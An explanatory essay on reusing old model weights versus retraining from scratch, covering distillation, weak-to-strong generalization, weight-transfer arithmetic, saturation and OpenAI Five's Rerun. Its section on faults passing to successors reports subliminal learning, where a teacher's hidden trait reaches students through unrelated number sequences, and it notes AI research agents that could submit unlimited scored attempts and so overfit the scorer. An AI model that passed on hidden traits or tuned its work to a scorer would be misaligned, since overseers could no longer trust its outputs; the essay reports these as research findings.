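On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. In an experiment in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a model with 8 billion weights scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after training on teachers' outputs. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports replicating the result, again with a fraction of the compute of reinforcement learning.

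Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a teacher provides feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. But the chip-hours cover only the student's last stage of training and leave out the compute already used to train a teacher with the ability.

Distillation also seems to have given the 8-billion-weight model abilities that reinforcement learning did not. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of AIME 2024 problems the model could solve stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% after distillation. This fits the argument of Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve, but the test has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to one more problem solved.

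Distillation can also combine several models' abilities. According to Hugging Face, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teacher models, each with its own training pipeline.

### When distillation saves compute

Developers of several model families, including Google's Gemma, have reported better results from distillation than from ordinary pretraining, but at least one other team found that it made models worse. Busbridge and colleagues tried to explain the difference. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some experiments they held the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and training text, and in others they did the reverse. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss on ordinary text, and compared that loss with the loss of a model trained without a teacher.

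The comparison depends on which costs count. With the usual approximations for the compute used per weight and token, the total is

compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × T × D + 6 × T × E

The student has N weights and trains on D tokens, and the teacher has T weights and was trained on E tokens. The three terms are, in order, the compute needed to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's training text, and to train the teacher.

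Suppose a student with 1 billion weights is trained on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion weights and was trained on 140 billion tokens. Training the student takes 0.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, running the teacher on the student's tokens takes 1.4 × 10²¹, and training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10²¹. Running the teacher therefore takes more than twice as much compute as training the student. A developer can save the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for further students, which spreads that compute over several models.

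Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always produces a better student than distillation for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation is better up to an amount of student training that grows with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up, even if none of the teacher's compute is counted.

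Ordinary training eventually produces a better model than distillation because a model learning from text is limited only by its own size and training, while a distilled model is also limited by the quality of its teacher. In the fitted formula, a student with unlimited weights and data converges to the teacher's loss. Past a certain point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student because the student has too much trouble imitating it, an effect known as the capacity gap.

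A company with a finished model already has a teacher, so distillation should work well for making smaller and cheaper models, or a successor it wants to train only briefly. A flagship successor, which will train for as long as the budget allows, may well train past the point where distillation during pretraining is worthwhile.

The experiments don't measure how a better training method would affect when ordinary training catches up with distillation. Teachers and students had the same basic design, and Busbridge and colleagues measured prediction loss rather than skills such as reasoning. With a better method, ordinary training would probably catch up sooner, because the new model would learn more from text while the old teacher stayed the same.

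### Can a student exceed its teacher?

Students sometimes outperform their teachers, including in some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs. Distillation would be of limited use for making a more capable successor if they never did.

In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained students with exactly the same design as their teachers, and the students outperformed their teachers in both image recognition and language modelling. Their best networks had error rates of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 15.5% on CIFAR-100, the best results published at the time. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) attributes such gains mainly to the teacher's predictions, which become less certain and more varied with each generation.

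Repeating self-distillation over several rounds is a doubtful use of compute. The full born-again method averages the predictions of the networks from every round. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), this did worse on CIFAR-10 than averaging the predictions of networks trained independently from scratch.

A larger gain is possible when the student is already more capable than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI as a model of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They measured success as

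share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students almost always beat their teachers, by amounts that varied with the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

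Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The large model could outperform its teacher because it had learned most of what it needed during its own pretraining. The labels mainly indicated which task to perform. A company can use an old model's labels this way to adapt a more capable successor, but it still has to pay for the pretraining that makes the successor more capable.

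A later test recovered nearly the whole gap, though only under favourable conditions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap in predicting chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

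Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But when the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The AI agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which makes it easier to find a method that fits one pair of models and one dataset. Anthropic accepts that such methods may not work elsewhere, but suspects that its production trial was too simple to settle the question.

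### Reusing old agents in reinforcement learning

A student can also surpass its teacher if it has another source of feedback. In reinforcement learning on games, the score measures how well the student plays, independently of the teacher. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* to pass the abilities of old game-playing agents to new ones with better designs.

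Researchers began with DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari video games, already trained on 200 million frames of play. They replaced its optimizer with Adam, lowered the learning rate and changed how it estimated future rewards. After 20 million more frames, it matched a DQN trained from scratch with Adam for 400 million. The extra training took a few hours instead of a week. This result is more encouraging for changing optimizers than the fine-tuning experiments on language models, although the other two changes may also have contributed.

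Further training brought little more, because the old network had only three convolutional layers (layers that detect patterns in images). Agarwal and colleagues therefore made a new agent with 15 such layers and a better learning algorithm. To pass on the old agent's ability, they trained the new one with

loss = loss from the game's rewards + λ × distillation loss

and reduced λ to zero as training went on. The new agent beat its teacher within 5 million frames and stayed ahead of an identical agent trained from scratch throughout a run of 50 million. The agent without a teacher needed another 50 million frames, or 48 hours on one chip, to catch up.

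With distillation alone, the new agent played about as well as its teacher. With a constant λ, it improved on the teacher but soon levelled off. Only the agent whose λ fell to zero kept improving. In a separate test on ten games, several earlier methods of learning from a teacher failed to produce a student that beat it, and some of those students got much worse when the researchers withdrew the teacher.

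The head start did not always last. On a task in which a simulated human figure learns to run, the agent with a teacher was ahead for the first 10 million steps, and then the agent trained from scratch caught up. In a simulator for steering high-altitude balloons, one redesigned agent beat its teacher, but continuing to train the teacher's own weights worked even better. The researchers think this was because the teacher had trained for 40 days on a wider range of conditions, and its weights held knowledge that did not show in the behavior the student learned from.

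Large projects had already relied on such methods. Agarwal and colleagues recount that OpenAI trained its system for the game Dota 2 over ten months, changing the design repeatedly and enlarging the trained network to avoid restarting. A team training a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube used on-policy distillation to start redesigned networks from old ones.

Language models get similar outside feedback when a program can check their answers, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1. A developer could use an old reasoning model to start training a new one, then gradually switch to rewards based on checked answers. For writing and other work without a reliable check, a successor has less feedback to help it surpass its teacher.

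### Moving post-training to a new base model

A company that pretrains a new base model then has to turn it into an assistant. The company can rerun the old model's post-training, reusing the example answers, graders and tests. This works with any architecture and lets the new model find solutions that the old one could not, but the company pays for the computation again.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested a much cheaper method. They subtracted the old base model's weights from those of the old assistant, which leaves the change that post-training made, and added that change to the new base:

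new assistant = new base + (old assistant − old base)

If a weight was 0.50 in the old base, 0.53 in the old assistant and 0.48 in the new base, it becomes 0.51. This takes no training at all. Lin and colleagues tried it on two versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights:

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + change from 3.0 | Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant | Meta's Llama 3.0 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
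| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |

The addition turned a base model that followed instructions poorly into a good assistant. Apart from its instruction following, however, the resulting model performed similarly to the old Llama 3.0 assistant, and in mathematics it was far behind the assistant Meta had made with newer post-training. The two base models had similar scores, so the new one had little extra ability to contribute.

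The same arithmetic can apply newer post-training to an older base model. When Lin and colleagues added the weight changes from Llama 3.1's post-training to the Llama 3.0 base, the resulting model scored 44.7 on MATH, compared with 28.8 for the original Llama 3.0 assistant. This is a rare case in which a developer can give an existing base model a later advance with little extra compute, if someone has already trained the later version.

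The method needs two networks with the same shape, because each weight in one must have a counterpart in the other. That rules out most changes of architecture or size. The base models must also be closely related. Lin and colleagues showed this with five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Three came from the main stage of pretraining and two from a later stage with better text. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics problems and added the resulting change in weights to the other checkpoints.

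The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5% after. Instead of fine-tuning it directly, adding the weight change from fine-tuning the checkpoint just before it gave 77.1%, but adding the change from the earliest checkpoint cut its score to 19.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works when the two sets of weights are close enough that mixing them still gives a good network. Two models that started from different random weights would be much less likely to meet that condition.

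A bad transfer can still be a useful starting point. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged model, its score rose from 19.6% to 78.6%, about three points higher than with direct fine-tuning. Some of that gain may come from extra training, since the added change already included one round of fine-tuning on the same problems.

When the models differ in size, a developer can transfer abilities through their predictions instead of their weights. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) guides a student with three models, two with 4 billion weights each, from before and after reinforcement learning, and one with 8 billion. Running all three made each training step 20% longer than on-policy distillation with a single teacher.

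### Faults that pass to the successor

A student model can inherit its teacher's faults along with its abilities. Busbridge and colleagues warn that it will inherit the teacher's biases even if the text used for distillation is free of them.

A fault can pass to a student even through text that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. Students fine-tuned on the numbers alone sometimes named cats as their favourite animal. The effect appeared in OpenAI models and in an open Qwen model, and other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning. If that is right, the risk should be smaller for a successor whose developer trains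 all its weights.

Burns and colleagues measured how much student models copied their teachers' ordinary mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right. The students in the study often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that, which is possible only if they repeated some of the teachers' errors.

Longer training made students copy more of their teachers' errors. When the teacher was much weaker, the student often improved at first and then declined before finishing one pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points. A developer would need correct answers to find that moment, and would not have them in the situation Burns and colleagues had in mind. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, and the term that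 rewards confident disagreement reduced the copying further.

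## When training from scratch beats reusing old weights

A company that starts again from random weights gives up training it has already paid for. The simplest way to value that training is to assume, as before, that progress adds up. Suppose a model has 100 units of progress after 100 days with the old method, and researchers then find a method 4 times as efficient. After t more days with the new method,

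existing model = 100 + 4t

new model = 4t

| Days with the new method | Existing model | New model | Existing model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 500 | 400 | 25% |
| 400 | 1,700 | 1,600 | 6% |

The existing model stays 100 units ahead, but that lead matters less and less. The new model is always 25 days behind, because the new method needs 25 days to redo 100 days of old training. In general, the delay is the length of the old training divided by the efficiency gain.

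The percentage increase in training text matters more than the absolute increase because training has diminishing returns. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, fitted a curve to models trained from scratch. On that curve, doubling the training text removes about 6% of the loss that more text can eliminate. Adding only 6% more text removes about 0.6%, which users would hardly notice.

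If the existing model can use the whole advance, a new one never quite catches up. But often the existing model can use only part of it. Suppose the existing model starts 100 units ahead and, once converted, gains 3 units a day, while a new one gains 4. The new model draws level when 4t = 100 + 3t, which is after 100 days. If the converted model gains 3.5 units a day, it takes 200 days. So even if progress adds up perfectly, a new model will pull ahead in a long enough run whenever the old weights can't use the whole advance.

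### Testing whether old and new training add up

In their main experiments, Liew and Kato studied how a model progresses when it has already had a lot of training. They did more than 450 runs, starting from base models with 15 million to 1 billion weights. They first trained each model on general web text for varying lengths of time. Then they either continued training it on code or mathematics, or enlarged it and trained it on more web text.

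Of the several formulas tested for the final loss, one depended only on the total number of tokens in the two stages, which is the additive assumption. Its typical error was 0.021 for code and 0.024 for mathematics, about 13 times that of the best-fitting formula. It also did badly for enlarged models. The additive assumption should still work when a developer continues training the same network on the same kind of text, but then there is little reason to consider training from scratch.

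The best formula was

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × log D₁) + E

L is the final loss, D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. The other letters are positive constants, and E is the loss that would remain however long training went on. The term D₁^(−α₁) reflects the better start that a longer first stage gives the second. The closer the exponent of D₂ is to zero, the less each additional token in the second stage lowers the loss. Because α₃ × log D₁ grows with the length of the first stage, it pushes this exponent towards zero. A reused model therefore saturates, meaning that the longer its first stage was, the more slowly it improves in the second.

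For models doubled in size by stacking copies of their layers, Liew and Kato give α₂ as 0.119 and α₃ as 0.003, in a version of the formula with an extra term for model size. If the small model has trained on 10 billion tokens, the natural logarithm of D₁ is 23.0, and the exponent is

−0.119 + 0.003 × 23.0 = −0.050

Ten times as much second-stage text then multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. The same calculation for longer first stages gives:

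| Tokens used to train the small model | Exponent for further tokens | Reduction in removable loss from 10 times as much further text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.050 | 11% |
| 100 billion | −0.043 | 9% |
| 1 trillion | −0.036 | 8% |
| None (new model from scratch) | −0.092 | 19% |

The published constants have only three decimal places, so the exponents for the stacked models could be off by more than 0.01. The 1-trillion row is also an extrapolation, since the largest base model trained on at most 74 billion tokens. The gap between the stacked models and the new one is much larger than the rounding error.

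Saturation may also make a better method less useful to an old model than to a new one, even when there is no technical obstacle to applying it. Suppose a new method has the same effect as using four times as much text. With these exponents, it would cut the removable loss by 12% for a new model, but by only 5% for a model stacked after 1 trillion tokens. Liew and Kato used the same methods in both stages, so they did not test this directly.

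Models that kept their original size saturated less. A model that continued training on code after 1 trillion tokens of web text had an exponent of about −0.098, close to the −0.113 of a new model trained on code. A company that only wants to add new text therefore has less reason to train from scratch than one that wants to enlarge its model.

The usual precautions for continued training apparently leave most of the saturation in place. In some runs, a quarter of the second-stage text came from the first stage. Others started from weights saved before the learning rate had fallen. The formula fitted these runs too, and removing its saturation term increased its error by a factor of 1.7 to 3.

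The cause of saturation is uncertain. Heavily trained models had larger gradients in the second stage, which suggests they were in a steep region where progress is difficult. But Liew and Kato found no clear relationship between saturation and the size of the weights or the unevenness of the training curves.

### When a new model overtakes a reused one

Liew and Kato stacked a model with 0.5 billion weights to make one with 1 billion, and trained another 1-billion-weight model from scratch for comparison. The stacked model was better at first, no matter how long the smaller model had been trained, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after enough tokens.

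The comparison counts only second-stage tokens, so it leaves out the training of the small model. That is appropriate for a company that already has a finished model, but it overstates the benefit of stacking for a company that would have to train the small model first.

For a model with 100 billion weights, Liew and Kato predict that stacking would stop being worthwhile at about 13 trillion tokens, assuming that both stages are equally long. The break-even point falls as models get larger. Developers already train on more than 13 trillion tokens, as Zhipu did for GLM-5. But the prediction is for models a hundred times larger than any in the experiments, and GLM-5 has a different kind of architecture, so the prediction is stronger evidence that a break-even point exists than of where it is.

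Training from scratch can also overtake reusing old weights when the network stays the same size. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared single-language models trained from scratch with ones that started from a model already trained on a mixture of more than 400 languages. For models with 2 billion weights, the warm start was better until somewhere between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, after which training from scratch was better. This is an unusually hard test of reusing weights, because the starting model had to share its limited capacity among so many languages. A general-purpose model that continued training on similar text might keep its advantage for much longer.

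Liew and Kato's formula also predicts that a stacked model whose predecessor trained for less time should eventually overtake one whose predecessor trained for longer, because more training before stacking slows progress afterward. They looked for this by doubling a model with 15 million weights and training it on up to 28 billion more tokens. By then the versions differed by less than the estimated noise.

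In the larger stacked model, a longer first stage still gave a lower loss at the end of training, but the advantage shrank as predicted. After 148 billion further tokens, starting from a predecessor trained on 74 billion tokens rather than 9 billion lowered the loss by 0.0083. After 258 billion, the difference was 0.0043. So there is fairly good evidence that old training becomes less valuable, but no clear evidence from these runs that it eventually does harm.

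### Heavily trained models are easier to damage

Post-training may also work less well on a reused model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving throughout its 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the copy from 2.3 trillion. It did about as well as the copy from 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pretraining had brought no lasting benefit on that test.

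To find out why, the researchers trained models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, extra pretraining improved a model faster than it increased its fragility, so the noisy version improved too. Later, fragility grew faster than the model improved, and the noisy version got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

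They also proved that this can happen in a simple linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ changes the noisy network's loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Here d is the number of dimensions in the data and γ is the size of the noise. If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, then 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a strong pattern with σ = 1 can lower the loss by up to 0.5. Learning a weak one with σ = 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06, because the noise can disrupt what was learned and the pattern is too weak to make up for that. Late in a long training run, the model learns mostly weak patterns.

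Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning with smaller steps sometimes limits the damage, but that steps small enough to protect the old abilities can be too small to teach the new task well.

The models with 7 billion weights showed no such harm after training on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight. The 1-billion-weight model had trained on roughly 2,500 tokens per weight when the harm appeared. Meta's Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight, so some widely used models may be close to the range where fragility matters.

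Some of the fragility may come from how pretraining ends. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute it to the fall in the learning rate. They use a measure called sharpness, which is how steeply the error curves upwards when the weights move in the worst direction. For plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches

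2 / learning rate

At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on sharpness (how steeply the loss curves around the network's weights) is 200, and at 0.001 it is 2,000. Large steps would throw a network out of a narrow valley in the loss, but small ones allow it to settle there, and fine-tuning can then push it up the steep sides. Language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, which haven't been proven to follow this rule exactly, though Rofin and colleagues cite several studies with consistent results.

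If lowering the learning rate makes a model harder to modify, a developer can keep a more adaptable version by saving a copy before the rate falls. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that lowering the rate does make a model less adaptable, although it improves pretraining results. The lower rate is probably only part of the explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and those trained for longer were still more fragile.

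Pretraining loss is a poor guide to how well a model will respond to further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that two models with similar loss can differ in how easily they adapt. The strength of weight decay, which is AdamW's pull on the weights towards zero, affects how easily a model adapts later.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The clearest large-scale comparison of old and new weights comes from OpenAI's ten-month project to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained the system, OpenAI Five, by reinforcement learning on games against itself. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain how the company adapted the system without restarting its training.

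OpenAI modified the trained network more than twenty times, a process it called surgery. Some changes gave the network new information, such as when certain objects would appear. Others let it control actions that hand-written rules had handled, or adapted it to a new version of the game. The largest change increased the network from 44 million to 157 million weights.

Each time, OpenAI aimed for a new network that played as well as the old one. When the network gained a new input, for instance, the company set the weights attached to it to zero, so that the input had no effect until training changed those weights. It introduced new actions gradually, raising the share of training games that included them from zero to 100%. It also kept the learning rate at zero for several hours after an operation, so that the optimizer's running averages could adjust.

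In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions. OpenAI then trained a second network, called Rerun, from random weights with the final design.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Changed more than 20 times | Final design from the start |
| Period | June 2018 to April 2019 | May to July 2019 |
| Training compute | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP by the championship match | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

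Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower standard. (The compute figures cover only the calculations that updated the weights, which accounted for about 30% of the cost of a run.)

This is hard to reconcile with additive accounting. If old and new training simply added up, the old network should have stayed ahead, because it had a ten-month head start and by the end was training with almost the same design as Rerun.

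Saturation is one possible reason, but the old network was also still shaped by earlier decisions. Surgery could add parts much more easily than it could remove them, so OpenAI kept inputs it no longer needed and held them at fixed values. While investigating a failed operation, a team member set 128 leftover weights to zero, and the modified network won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Training had never produced this improvement. OpenAI had also experimented with settings during the main run because it could not afford separate tests, and some of those experiments went badly.

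However, Rerun's design, settings and training software all came out of the preceding ten months. Berner and colleagues point out that nobody could have run it at the beginning, because OpenAI learned what to build from the earlier run. The one-fifth compute figure covers only training the finished design and excludes the work of finding it.

The match between the two networks may also have favoured Rerun, which trained entirely on the latest version of the game. OpenAI Five had only a few weeks to adjust to that version after months on older ones.

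Always retraining from scratch would have been much worse. Twenty major changes at two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. In practice, OpenAI would have made fewer changes, and it would have had no strong network for testing features that matter only in expert play. It also switched to a new version of the game eight days before facing the champions, which would have been too late to train a new network.

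Training from scratch also had a problem. One item in the game is very powerful, but players drop it when they die, and an opponent can pick it up. When the item was available from the beginning, networks trained from scratch could play worse and worse. The old network had avoided this, probably because OpenAI added the item only after the network had learned to play for the team. A developer that restarts with every improvement at once can lose the benefit of having added them in a particular order.

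OpenAI's experience with Dota 2 supports keeping the old weights while the design is still changing and retraining from scratch once it has settled. The reasons for waiting to retrain seem just as relevant to a company whose AI systems find a new improvement every few weeks, although language models differ from game-playing models in many ways and pretraining text changes less abruptly than the game's rules did.

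### Choosing between old weights and new ones

A developer with a new advance can work through four questions:

1. What does the advance change? If it concerns serving, prompts or post-training, the existing model can use it without new pretraining. Better text is a good candidate for continued training, and a new optimizer is a less certain one. Some architectural changes, such as sparse attention, have a tested conversion. A new tokenizer or a much wider network is a strong reason to start again.

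2. How heavily trained is the existing model? The number of tokens per weight is a rough guide, and a small experiment is a better one. The developer can train a small model to the same number of tokens per weight, continue it with the new method, and compare it with a small model trained from scratch.

3. How much further training does the developer plan? If the new training will be worth much less than the old, the old weights are likely to win. If it will be worth several times as much, the head start becomes small, and saturation or an advance that the old model can only partly use may cancel it.

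4. When does the developer need the result? A new model needs at least the old training time divided by the efficiency gain just to catch up, and then it needs post-training. If the deadline comes sooner, the developer has to use the old weights for now, even if a new model would eventually be better.

If the company with the 100-day-old model and a method 4 times as efficient must release in 30 days, it should update the existing model, because a new one would catch up only 5 days before the release. If it has 400 days and full use of its chips, starting again gives up a lead of at most 6% and lets it correct every early decision it regrets. For deadlines in between, it can split its chips and keep improving the old model for its users while the new one trains, though both will progress more slowly.

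## What a new pretraining run costs, how long it takes and how often developers do one

A developer that starts again from random weights spends money, waits months, and uses chips that could have done other work. The final pretraining run is the most visible expense, but the developer also runs many smaller experiments beforehand and does post-training and testing afterward.

### What developers pay for

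Outsiders usually estimate the price of a run from its compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

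Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, the company's 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 112 million chip-hours, or 47,000 chips running throughout. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu consider 15% to 35% utilisation plausible for pretraining, at prices from $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Those ranges put the cost between $120 million and $560 million, so any estimate made this way is rough.

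The cost of DeepSeek-V3 is easier to estimate because DeepSeek published its chip-hours. The final run, in 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at the same prices. A cluster of 2,000 chips would finish it in about 58 days. The cost excludes the research that led up to the run.

That research usually costs far more than the run. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs, including post-training, with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development. The total also covers experiments, text that models generate for training, and models the companies never release. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

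| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less certain because Epoch AI assembled it from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years, so Epoch assumed two years and doubled that figure.

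MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video models. Without them, it falls to 12.2%, which is slightly too low because the total still includes the experiments for those models. The table measures spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

The figures above are mostly for 2024 and early 2025, and budgets have grown a lot since. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The OpenAI figure includes running models for users, and neither company's figure separates out the cost of final training runs.

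For a developer deciding whether to update an existing model or train a new one, the extra cost of starting again is probably closer to that of the final run, plus the post-training it has to repeat, than to the whole research budget. The company has to test an advance before using it on either route, and it would run many of the other experiments anyway. Denain and Wu make a similar point about competitors, who could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost once they know which ideas work. OpenAI's Rerun was also cheap because the company already knew what worked.

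Skipping the experiments is risky. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news publication Transformer, quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on the need to be sure of the algorithm before paying for a large run. The article also discusses Grok 4, which xAI pretrained on more data than any earlier model but which was not clearly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI put resources into scale that other companies put into finding better methods.

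A pretraining run also uses chips that the developer needs for other work. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments.

These estimates rarely list evaluation separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does give a figure for related work, estimating that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour during training and evaluation takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored.

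### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to post-training.

Until then, most language models had received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Then came reasoning models, whose extra training gives about the same benefit as ten times the pretraining. Epoch's illustration replaces $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with $20 million and $2 million. (Those are round numbers. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million.)

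OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, combining them with the benefits of a larger model. According to Epoch, it didn't because this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning has to run the model repeatedly, so every experiment on a large model is slow and expensive, and a longer programme would have needed good training problems that OpenAI did not yet have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

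This is an outsider's reconstruction of OpenAI's motives, but it is consistent with the costs. It also shows how an algorithmic advance can change which base model is worth using. On this account, OpenAI dropped the larger, more expensive base model because it could not improve that model quickly enough.

Although GPT-5's final training run was cheaper than GPT-4.5's, its development probably used more compute in total. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

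The saving could not last. When post-training is 1% of the compute budget, tripling it adds only 2% to the total. But one estimate that Epoch cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon match pretraining, and tripling it would then make the total much larger. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

There is no good public figure to check that against. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for GPT-5.5. If the guess is right, large-scale pretraining returned sooner than You thought, because he had expected no new 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run before 2027.

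### How long a new model takes

The time it takes to produce a new model includes the pretraining run and the period from the end of that run to the release. The release dates below come from *GPT-6* (Thompson, 2026), a personal website that tracks OpenAI's models. The dates on which training ended also come from that site, except the one for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Length of the final run | End of the run | Release |
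|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90 to 100 days | August 2022 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4.5 | 90 to 165 days | September 2024 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | No estimate | March 2026 | April 2026 |
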